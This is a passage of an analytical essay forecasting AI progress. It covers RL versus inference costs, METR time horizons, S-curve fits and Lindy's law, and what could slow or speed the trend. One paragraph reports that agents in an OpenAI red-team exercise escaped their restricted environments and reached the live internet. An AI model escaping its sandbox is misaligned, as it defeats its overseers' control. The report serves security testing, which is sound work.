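A developer pays for training once but pays for reasoning every time the model answers, so whether extra training or extra reasoning is cheaper depends on how much people use the model.

Suppose pretraining cost $200 million, and computing all the answers that users will ever request from the model costs $100 million. If RL has cost only $2 million so far, increasing it tenfold costs another $18 million. By Ord's rule, making answers three times as long would give the same improvement but cost another $200 million, so RL is clearly the better deal.

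Once the developer is spending $200 million on RL, increasing RL tenfold costs another $1.8 billion, while tripling the length of answers still costs $200 million. Longer answers are therefore cheaper, unless users send more than nine times as many requests. A company with enough customers could keep scaling up RL long after it became expensive.

Ord doubts that customers would pay for answers that are much longer. In the forum discussion, he estimates that many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI and that most would not go beyond $10 in the near future. That would allow a single tenfold increase in the cost of consumers' answers. After that, inference per answer could grow only as fast as computing became more efficient, which he puts at about threefold a year. On those figures, the thousandfold increase he equates with a GPT generation would take about four years. He allows that businesses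 might pay far more, especially for coding. A commenter expects that they would, because a model that can complete longer tasks does more valuable work.

Customers have spent more in total. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the next quarter. This growth weakens the idea that customers would soon stop paying for further scaling. But Ord's argument is about the price of each answer, and the totals don't show whether customers paid more per answer or requested more answers.

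A limited supply of compute could also restrict inference. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* judged that a shortage was probably near, particularly for AI agents that work through very long texts. It predicted that prices for the best capabilities would rise and everyday users would move to smaller models, but that efficiency was improving fast enough for those models to catch up quickly with the leading models of the day.

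### How quickly the same answer gets cheaper

In its February reply, Epoch AI accepts that inference is expensive at first but disputes that it stays expensive. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, while in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold a year.

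Developers can make a task cheaper by distilling a large model's reasoning into a smaller one, training models to reason more briefly, and running them with better software on cheaper hardware. In Epoch AI's example, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later at the fastest rate of decline in Epoch's range, and $2,000 at the slowest.

Epoch AI gives reasons to expect slower declines in cost. Models may need some minimum size for general ability, distilled models seem more brittle, and benchmarks may overstate distilled models' abilities. Falling costs for old capabilities don't determine what the next one will cost. The best available model sets the record on a benchmark, whatever its price. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) notes that much recent progress on advanced benchmarks has required more costly models, so scores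 can distort the picture of progress per dollar. Epoch AI's evidence suggests that each new capability becomes affordable within a few years, which matters a great deal for the use of AI but less for the slope of a trend through record-setting models.

### Longer tasks or more thinking per task?

Inference bills can also rise because models are doing more work, as Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He compares the cost of inference with what a person would charge for the same task.

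Suppose a person charges $100 an hour, and a model completes one-hour tasks for $5 each. If the next model completes ten-hour tasks for $50 each, the cost per task is ten times higher but still 5% of the human cost. Developers could repeat this kind of progress many times before AI labour became uncompetitive. If a ten-hour task instead costs $500 with the next model, that is half the human cost, and another such step would make the AI more expensive than a person. Only the second case is inference scaling in Greenblatt's sense.

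He expects a given model's cost to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, beyond which even much more compute helps little. Better models move that point to longer tasks. He suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this sustainable kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably required much more compute relative to human cost.

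The distinction exposes a weakness in Ord's argument, since higher inference costs are no obstacle if the model does proportionally more work. But Greenblatt's charts use invented data, and he says he only suspects that his view of 2025 is right. A reader of his post suggested checking directly whether inference costs double faster than the time horizon. If they do, models are becoming more expensive relative to people. Greenblatt's explanation also doesn't cover Ord's AIME results, because the problems stayed the same length while the models wrote much more to solve them.

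### RL's share of training compute in 2026

Public evidence about RL's share comes mostly from companies' own announcements. The earliest sign that RL had caught up with pretraining was a chart in xAI's July 2025 launch video for Grok 4, which Ord reads as showing about equal compute for the two. In November 2025, he thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

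The clearest disclosures of 2026 are from Cursor, which makes software for programmers. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) reports that Cursor scaled RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than pretraining had. Scores on Cursor's internal coding benchmark kept rising. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) reports that 85% of the new model's compute went into additional training and RL on top of Kimi K2.5, a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

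Composer 2.5 uses the same base model as Composer 2 but scores higher. Its score rose from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and from 52.2% to 63.2% on Cursor's own benchmark. Gains therefore continued after post-training had overtaken pretraining in compute, at least for one company's models on coding tests. The 85% is an upper limit on RL's share of compute, because it also includes Cursor's continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5 before RL.

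Cursor is a poor guide to the largest developers, though. It started with a base model that another company had already paid for, so it had no reason to balance spending on RL against spending on pretraining. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), using ten times the total compute, which is consistent with the cost table above.

Research on how a developer should divide a compute budget points to smaller shares for RL. From chess experiments, Shen and colleagues calculated that RL should get about 20% of total compute when the best model size was 50 million parameters, and about 28% when it was 680 million. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) found in a simplified mathematical model that pretraining should get the largest share, and that RL's best share first rises and then falls as the budget grows.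 Neither result gives the right share for a leading language model. A commenter in the discussion of Ord's essay argued that RL might take most of the compute anyway, because it can teach skills that no existing text covers and because text for pretraining will run out.

For the models that set records in 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, the share is unknown.

### Did the predicted slowdown arrive?

The ECI shows no slowdown up to September 2026, when Astra scored slightly above the trend line for reasoning models. How much this counts against the forecasts depends on when RL growth slowed and how much of the earlier acceleration it caused.

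We can estimate the effect of a slowdown by assuming that RL compute caused the whole difference between the ECI's older pace of 6 points a year and its pace of 14 since reasoning models appeared, and that RL's contribution is proportional to the growth in the logarithm of RL compute. If growth in RL compute slowed from a thousandfold to fourfold a year, that contribution would fall by 80%, and the ECI would rise by about 7.6 points a year. If the slowdown had begun with GPT-5 in August 2025, the record would have been about 158 in September 2026, but it was 167. If it had begun in May 2026, Astra would have scored only about 2 points below the trend, well within the normal variation between releases.

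The record is therefore hard to reconcile with an early and severe slowdown, but it provides little evidence for or against one that began in mid-2026. It also doesn't show whether growth in RL compute ever slowed as You expected. Progress might have continued because leading developers had not reached the limit, or because larger base models and better recipes made up for slower growth in RL compute.

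Josh You's forecast that RL would catch up within about a year seems right for xAI, if Ord read its chart correctly, but can't be checked for OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. He also suggested that progress might then slow, which had not happened by September 2026. Because he presented the slowdown as a possibility and named conditions under which it would not happen, his suggestion is better described as unconfirmed than as wrong.

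Continued progress in 2026 doesn't contradict Ord's forecast. In the October 2025 version of his essay, he expected cheap RL scaling to end after one more tenfold increase, but a month later he allowed for a further tenfold or hundredfold. At the growth rate of total compute, a hundredfold increase takes more than three years. He also told commenters that his main claim was that compute growth would contribute less to progress, and that an overall slowdown was a secondary expectation.

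He concluded that only inference compute was left to scale, because he thought pretraining had stalled and RL was near its limit. The claim about pretraining looks mistaken so far. Developers appear to have returned to larger pretraining runs in 2026, which add capability directly and give RL a better model to work with.

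## Can a plateau be recognised before it arrives?

Ord and Josh You predicted a slowdown from its causes, such as the rising price of RL. Other researchers have fitted an S-curve to past results to estimate where progress will level off. This rarely gives a useful warning, because an S-curve far below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential, and measurements of AI systems are too imprecise to tell the two apart.

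### How far an S-curve falls below an exponential

Long before its inflection point, the logistic curve y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) is very close to the exponential L × e^(k(t − t₀)). Dividing the first by the second gives:

y / exponential = 1 − y/L

The curve therefore falls below the matching exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. It is 10% lower when it has reached a tenth of the ceiling and 50% lower at the inflection point, where it has reached half.

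In the following invented example, the time horizon starts at about one hour and doubles every four months. All values are in hours except those in the last column.

| Month | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 500 | S-curve, ceiling 50 | Shortfall, ceiling 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 8 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 7% |
| 12 | 8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 14% |
| 16 | 16 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 24% |
| 20 | 32 | 30.1 | 19.5 | 39% |
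| 24 | 64 | 56.7 | 28.1 | 56% |
| 28 | 128 | 101.9 | 36.0 | 72% |

After a year, the three curves are still close together, with the one that never levels off at 8 hours, the one that will level off at 500 hours at 7.9, and the one that will level off at 50 hours at 6.9.

METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480. The top of the interval is 2.2 times the central estimate, so a model measured with the same relative precision could fall 55% below the exponential before its interval excluded the exponential's value. With a ceiling of 50 hours, the shortfall would reach 55% around month 24, just after the inflection point. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours around an estimate of 12. At that precision, the interval would not exclude the exponential's value until the shortfall reached 82%, almost nine months after the inflection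 point. METR's measurements are least precise for the newest models, where a bend would appear.

The growth rate of the time horizon is a better warning sign of a plateau than its level, because some errors shift every model's horizon by a similar factor without changing the doubling time much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that systematic errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on its harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

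On an S-curve, the growth rate falls in step with the share of the ceiling reached, so growth is a quarter slower a quarter of the way up. A four-month doubling time becomes 5.3 months at that point and eight months at the inflection point, halfway up. But a slowdown about as small as the first can happen without a plateau. The time horizon doubled every 80 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then every 113 days up to Claude Opus 4.5, after which growth sped up again.

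### A ceiling of seven hours, or a hundred

The same three models show how unstable an estimated ceiling can be. A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers, so we can fit one exactly to GPT-4o at 5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour and Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours. Its inflection point is in October 2025 and its ceiling is about nine hours. In December 2025, this curve would have implied that most of the progress was over, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours the following February.

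METR's interval for GPT-4o runs from 3 to 10 minutes. If we keep the other two models fixed, the ceiling drops to about seven hours with GPT-4o at 3 minutes and rises to roughly 100 hours with it at 10 minutes. The forecast for the best future models thus depends mostly on whether a 2024 model could do 3-minute or 10-minute tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian found those tasks to be almost equally difficult.

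More data points would make the fit less fragile. The number needed depends on how much of the curve they cover. Forecasters in other fields have studied this with artificial data.

### What simulations show

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, fitted some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data. They found, as a rule of thumb, that if the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. This accuracy requires data that already reach the inflection point, errors far smaller than METR's, and a process that really follows a logistic curve.

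In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier picked an S-curve at random, added noise to points along it and refitted the curve as more points became available. The estimate was very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the nearly straight middle section, even with more than 40 points. The fit matched the original curve only once the data had begun to level off.

The errors also tend to put the ceiling too low. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, writes that all fitting programs generally have this bias and that noisier data make it worse. He had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves over 22 years, by his own count. To compensate, he usually makes several fits that weight the data differently and keeps the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, though he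 points out that this was within the expected error.

Modis also asks for a reason to expect an S-curve, ideally that something is multiplying while competing for a limited resource. RL on a fixed set of problems comes reasonably close, since the model uses up the useful ones. This may be part of why Khatri and colleagues could predict how their runs would end, although they needed data from well past the midpoint. For AI capability as a whole, nobody has identified the limited resource or measured how much of it is left.

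### The Wharton forecasts

The best-known attempt to find the bend is by Ge, Bastani and Bastani, in a February 2026 paper. The same paper contains the theorem about products of S-curves described earlier. They fitted curves to METR's original data, using the 15 models that METR had labelled as state of the art, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025).

Ge and colleagues first fitted a single S-curve relating the time horizon to the release date. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. They presented this result as a direct challenge to METR's report that its own S-curve fits put the inflection point far in the future.

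Their second model is the product of base ability and reasoning described earlier, each following an S-curve. They fitted it to AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks rather than to the horizons METR had calculated. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and reasoning was expected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. They interpret this to mean that base models stopped improving quickly because scaling had become too expensive, and that reasoning then kept overall ability growing for a while.

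They also tried exponentials and splines for the two abilities. The table compares how closely all the curves match METR's horizons. The last column is the square root of the published mean squared error.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 5 minutes |
| Two abilities, S-curves | Success on individual tasks | 14 minutes |
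| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 18 minutes |
| Two abilities, splines | Success on individual tasks | 23 minutes |
| Two abilities, exponentials | Success on individual tasks | 54 minutes |

The S-curves do well here, but the comparison is in-sample, meaning it tests each curve on the models used to fit it. This favours curves with more adjustable numbers, and the two-ability models have more than METR's line. The single S-curve has a further advantage because its fit minimised the error that the table reports.

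The bottom row shows how much the choice of target matters. The two-exponential model becomes a single exponential like METR's when the reasoning factor has almost no effect, so if it had been fitted to the same target, it should have done about as well as METR's line or better. Its typical error is three times as large, which reflects the fitting method and is very little evidence about whether growth is exponential.

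Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the comparison unfair because the fits optimised different things, and note that modelling only two abilities leaves out other causes of progress, such as better data and instruction tuning. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, but say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it are. They ask researchers to check the competing models against new data as it arrives.

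### Errors in minutes or in logarithms

METR and the Wharton team disagreed about the single S-curve largely because they measured errors differently. On its original tasks, METR measured 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4. A curve that predicted 110 and 17 minutes would be 27 minutes (20%) too low for GPT-5 and 8.5 minutes (100%) too high for GPT-4.

| | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
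|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 729 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4 | 72 | 0.48 |

The miss on GPT-5 counts ten times as much as the miss on GPT-4 when errors are in minutes, but only a tenth as much when they are in logarithms. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, because the older horizons are all close to zero on that scale. The recent horizons rose at a roughly constant rate, as an S-curve does near its middle, so the software placed the middle there.

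Fitting a logistic curve to the logarithms of METR's data means matching the whole history, in which the percentage growth rate rose. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate always falls, so the closest match is its early, nearly exponential part, which puts the inflection point far in the future.

Fitting the logarithms of the horizons suits these data better than fitting the minutes, because least-squares fitting works best when every point has about the same amount of error. METR's 95% interval is about 5 minutes wide for GPT-4 and 363 minutes wide for GPT-5. But the top of each interval is about four times the bottom, so the two estimates are about equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale. The S-curve's typical error of 5 minutes is also much smaller than the uncertainty in the recent horizons, so the curve is probably fitting some of the noise.

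Using logarithms removes the evidence for a bend in 2025, but it doesn't show that growth will stay exponential, because an S-curve with a distant ceiling would fit just as well. Ge and colleagues were right that METR's data could not rule out a plateau, but their stronger claim, that the inflection point had already passed, depended on using minutes rather than their logarithms.

### What later models did to the single curve

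An S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for the models on either side of 6 June 2025 as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 in April and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. The curve's height at an inflection point on that date must therefore be about 1 hour 40 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 3 hours 20 minutes.

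Claude Opus 4.5 was already above that ceiling. Anthropic released it in November 2025, the same month as the last model in the data set. METR's estimate of 5.3 hours comes from its newer set of tasks, which METR says raised the estimate by 11%, so the estimate on the original tasks was about 4.8 hours. The measurement was too imprecise on its own to refute the curve.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.6, made the curve hard to defend because its estimated horizon was 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. Part of the excess comes from the change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to a little over five hours, about the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, three times the raised ceiling.

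Forecasts of continued growth were also too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted a record of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her forecast in case the recent faster pace was real. By March, she considered the forecast much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The S-curve's failure therefore doesn't confirm the simple seven-month doubling, which was also too low, though by less.

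The conference version of the Wharton paper, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, replaces the original title's question with an assertion. Its abstract still claims that the inflection point has passed, and now also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### The two-part model is harder to test

The model with separate base and reasoning abilities made a safer forecast. According to Ge and colleagues, it roughly matches METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens. By that date, METR could no longer measure the leading models reliably.

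We can still estimate the plateau's height. A line that passes through GPT-5's original 137 minutes and doubles every 196 days reaches about seven hours in early July 2026, or 11 hours if we add 55% for the newer tasks. An S-curve has half its growth left at its inflection point, so the reasoning factor can at most double afterwards. If base ability had nearly levelled off by then, as the model implies, the plateau would be no higher than about 14 hours on the old tasks or 22 on the new. METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos falls between those two, so it can't confirm or rule out this estimate.

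The ECI gives a clearer indication, and it shows no sign of the predicted slowdown. The highest score rose by 4.5 points between Claude Fable 5 in June and GPT-6 Astra in September. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, that is about a doubling of the time horizon, so Astra would have achieved in three months nearly all the growth that the model predicts in total after June 2026. However, this is a single release, and the conversion is based on older and weaker models.

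Other results from after June point the same way:

- The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The study covers three unreleased models that finished training between July and October.
- METR's November update, with its longer tasks, found some capabilities still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America.
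- OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that agents' success on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%.

OpenAI's figures also allow a rough check on how fast the horizon is growing. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. On METR's original tasks, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds by about 1.8. If the same relationship holds at OpenAI, its horizon doubled about twice in seven months, or once every three to four months. OpenAI's horizon is much shorter than METR's, since agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, but it grew at a similar pace.

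Naam found much slower growth in OpenAI's data, but that finding covers only June to October and tasks completed with 80% success. Both calculations depend on which tasks staff chose to hand over, and in both, agents do much worse on real research than on METR's tasks. It is less clear whether that gap is growing, and four months of slow growth at 80% success would not by itself show that a ceiling is near.

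### Bends that forecasters called too early

Scott Alexander argues in a May 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that mistakes like the Wharton team's are common. He accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but says people wrongly treat this fact as evidence of when the flattening will happen, and tend to expect it around the time of their own analysis.

One of his examples is solar power. Successive editions of the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* predicted that the yearly growth in solar power would level off, but each year growth continued at about the same rate. (The essay wrongly attributes the forecasts to a "World Energy Organization".) Another example is birth rates. In countries where they were falling steadily, the United Nations repeatedly predicted that the decline would slow, but it didn't. Alexander thinks the decline may have ended in South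 Korea in 2025, while birth rates in Colombia and Chile were still falling.

Predictions of a plateau have also failed in AI. A 2022 forecast that high-quality training text would run out by 2024 was wrong. In autumn 2024, the press declared that scaling had stopped working, shortly before the steepest rise on METR's chart. The press was partly right about pretraining, but it mistook the limits of one method for the limits of progress overall.

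For anyone who doesn't know what drives a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law as a default, which is to expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. In his example, you wouldn't expect a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago to erupt in the next hour, but you might wait for one that erupted ten minutes ago. He thinks the rapid improvement of AI began in 2019, seven years ago, so he expects it to last about seven more. The same rule gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years.

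### Where the 22% comes from

The rule assumes that we come across a trend at a random moment in its life, so that the share already behind it is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. A trend that is t years old will end within another s years only if it has already used up more than t/(t + s) of its life. Therefore:

chance of ending within s years = s / (t + s)

With t = 7 and s = 2, the probability is 2/9, or 22%. With s = 7, it is one half, so the median forecast is seven more years.

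Alexander also says that a trend lasts as long again "on average", which needs a different calculation. The formula above is a Pareto distribution with an infinite average remaining life, because a few trends last extremely long. Using a Pareto distribution with an average remaining life of seven years instead raises the chance that the trend ends within two years from 22% to 40%. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what assuming a Pareto distribution means for AI, so 22% is best taken as an illustration.

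The starting date matters even more. The table applies the formula as of May 2026.

| Start of the trend | Age in years | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, start of the deep-learning boom | 14 | 13% |
| 2019, GPT-2 | 7 | 22% |
| April 2024, estimated break in the ECI | 2.1 | 49% |
| September 2024, first reasoning models | 1.7 | 54% |

Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. This supports using the lower rows, because Epoch AI found that the pace changed on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived. Someone asking whether AI will keep improving at all can reasonably count from 2019 or earlier. For someone asking whether the *current* pace will last, the rule gives about even odds of a change within two years. It doesn't predict whether that change would be a speed-up or a slowdown, and the last one was a speed-up.

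The examples also can't show how often predictions of a bend are right, because Alexander selected them as a "hall of fame" of bends that people called too early. Measuring that would require collecting forecasts before their outcomes were known, and counting the extrapolations that overshot as well. Alexander's essay includes one possible example of an overshoot, the airspeed record. An engineer who extrapolated it just before it stopped rising would have been badly wrong.

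### What knowing the causes adds

Alexander uses Lindy's law only as a fallback. He says the best forecasts come from understanding the process, as when an epidemiologist knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it.

A forecaster who knows how long progress usually lasts before a plateau can do far better than Lindy's law, as the history of computer chips shows. According to Burg and Ausubel, transistor density in a typical wave rose for about six years and then hardly changed for at least three. One year into such a rise, Lindy's law gives a 67% chance that it will end within two years, although it typically has five years left. Five years in, the law gives a 29% chance, although the rise will almost certainly end within that time. There have been too few AI training methods to provide a comparable record.

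Forecasts based on causes can also fail, as Villalobos and colleagues' forecast about training text did. In early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth, then about tenfold a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute spending. You's 2025 forecast was similar and had not come true by September 2026.

But people can check a forecast of this kind before progress slows. If RL's share of compute rises and progress doesn't slow, the forecast's explanation is wrong or incomplete. An S-curve fitted to release dates offers no such check, so anyone using it has to wait for the next model.

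## What could end the trend, or make it steeper?

AI progress could slow if compute grows more slowly, researchers fail to find another training method in time, gains stay confined to tasks that a program can check, or companies or governments decide to slow down. It could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research that improves them. OpenAI has projected that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028, while AI assistance already seems to have sped up research at Anthropic.

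### Slower growth in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate what would happen to METR's time horizon if developers could no longer expand their compute as fast as before. Their model has two formulas:

time horizon = F(A × C)

yearly change in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Doubling either has the same effect. F can be any smooth function. In the lower formula, which describes research, E is the compute developers use for experiments, λ is the return on those experiments, and β is the rate at which good ideas become harder to find.

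Because ideas get harder to find, a fixed amount of experimental compute (E) would bring shrinking percentage gains. Algorithms improve at a steady percentage rate only if E keeps growing, and that rate settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Slower compute growth therefore means both smaller training runs than there would otherwise be and slower algorithmic progress.

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Together with the two formulas, this implies that their growth rates are proportional. If the horizon doubles every seven months while compute grows fourfold a year, and compute growth then falls to twofold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would double every 14 months.

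The model assumes that compute, rather than the supply of human or AI researchers, limits research. It therefore excludes any scenario in which AI systems speed up research on a fixed stock of chips. Even with human researchers added to the formula, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% without them.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one consequence of the model. For models built with the same algorithms, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for every model family. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, estimating most horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. They estimate that ten times more training compute with unchanged algorithms multiplies the horizon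 by about 2.8.

The largest models fell somewhat below the line. Meta had trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%, but some flattening remained, and the team does not consider the evidence decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which a news report made public in 2025. Under those projections, compute keeps growing at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability would arrive only two years later, because more of the progress towards it happens before the slowdown. If the flattening at the top is real, that delay grows to seven years.

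The starting point of this forecast already looks out of date, because it uses the old seven-month doubling time and METR's estimate for the period since 2023 is closer to four months. The speed-up came with reasoning models, not with a known jump in compute growth, so the ratio between horizon growth and compute growth can change when a new method arrives. From 16 hours in spring 2026, a horizon that doubled every four months would reach a working month of about 167 hours by mid-2027. A compute slowdown in 2028 would come too late to delay that milestone, but it could still delay later ones.

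### Money, chips and electricity

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that bear on how long compute can keep growing. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's AI computing capacity is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the compute used in leading training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and the runs don't get longer, they need a 36% larger share of the world's chips each year, or nearly five times the share after five years. Longer runs have offset some of this increase, but Epoch AI expects leading developers to reach the useful limit on run length around 2027.

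Money is a looser limit for now. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns for safety*. That would pay for a run with 100 times GPT-4.5's pretraining compute, which would cost $20 billion on Epoch AI's illustrative figures, but not for one with 1,000 times, which would cost $200 billion.

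The final training run is also only part of the cost. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs used 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. At that ratio, a $20 billion run would come with $180 billion of other research compute. Cheaper chips would help, but spending that multiplies every year must eventually outgrow the economy, a possibility the paper describes as running out of GDP.

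Access to power and land depends partly on local politics. In the United States, opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and projects worth $85 billion have fallen through over three years. Anthropic raised about that much in one share offering, so the cancellations look more likely to delay data-centre construction than to stop it.

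Revenue from better models also helps fund their successors. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and Anthropic's has grown faster. But outside investors still provide most of the money, so spending depends on what they expect. Rapid progress now attracts more investment, and a visible slowdown could reduce it, which would slow progress further.

### No new method in time

Progress could slow even as compute keeps growing if developers use up the easy gains from reasoning before they find another method. Candidates for that method include continual learning, RL on much longer tasks, and systems in which many agents work together.

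Today's models normally keep the same weights after release, but a model with continual learning would update them while people use it. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that a similar discovery, an algorithm that learns from few examples during deployment, could turn progress on narrow tasks into much broader progress. They doubt that AI research agents, which do well on measurable improvements, will be as good at breakthroughs of this kind.

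RL on longer tasks would extend a method that already works, but each attempt would take far more compute. Cunningham and colleagues think that developers are only beginning to learn how to build good RL environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises), and that AI systems could help design them.

Teams of agents have produced some striking results in 2026. After a security incident in September, OpenAI used teams of agents to attack its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. But OpenAI didn't report how one agent would have done with the same total compute, so we can't tell whether teamwork is a new method or another way to spend more compute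 on each problem.

Two new methods have clearly arrived since developers began large-scale pretraining around 2018: instruction tuning in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. This counts RL and inference scaling as one method because they arrived together. Only the arrival of reasoning models coincided with a change of pace in Epoch AI's measures. The table is an original calculation that assumes new methods arrive at random at a constant rate.

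| What counts as an arrival | Arrivals in eight years | Chance of another within two years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning and reasoning | 2 | 39% | 6% to 84% |
| Reasoning only | 1 | 22% | 1% to 75% |

The ranges are so wide that, based on the record, a new method could be anywhere from very unlikely to nearly certain. The rate of discovery may also be changing. Far more people and compute now go into the search than in 2018, which should speed it up, but ideas may be getting harder to find. So we can't count on another step like reasoning or rule one out.

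Outsiders might also learn of a new method late. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company kept secret exactly what is speeding up its research because publishing it would risk giving other developers a roadmap.

If the gains specific to reasoning ran out and no new method replaced them, a reasonable guess is that progress would return to about the ECI's older pace of 6 points a year, provided compute kept growing.

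### Progress that stays narrow

The benchmarks behind the trend are weighted towards tasks that a program can score, and developers use the same kind of task for RL. Progress could therefore slow on much of the work people do while benchmark results kept improving.

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which determine economic output. A better algorithm might raise both at first. If suitable data for broad capabilities then runs short, each further improvement raises them less, while narrow capabilities continue to accelerate. In that case, they expect faster progress in software, games and mathematics than in messier work.

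Epoch AI's study found no speed-up on WeirdML, which may be an early sign of such a split. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's related caution that the index it used to measure progress at Anthropic covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

Economic data are also weak evidence that the models lack broad ability. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. But even broadly able models might have little effect on output at first, because firms can take years to reorganise around a new tool.

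Skills can also spread from one kind of task to another. A system trained only to do well on benchmarks might find a better way to learn, which would help with everything else. Researchers would need to measure performance on the same hard-to-check tasks repeatedly to find out whether the gap is widening.

### Decisions to slow down

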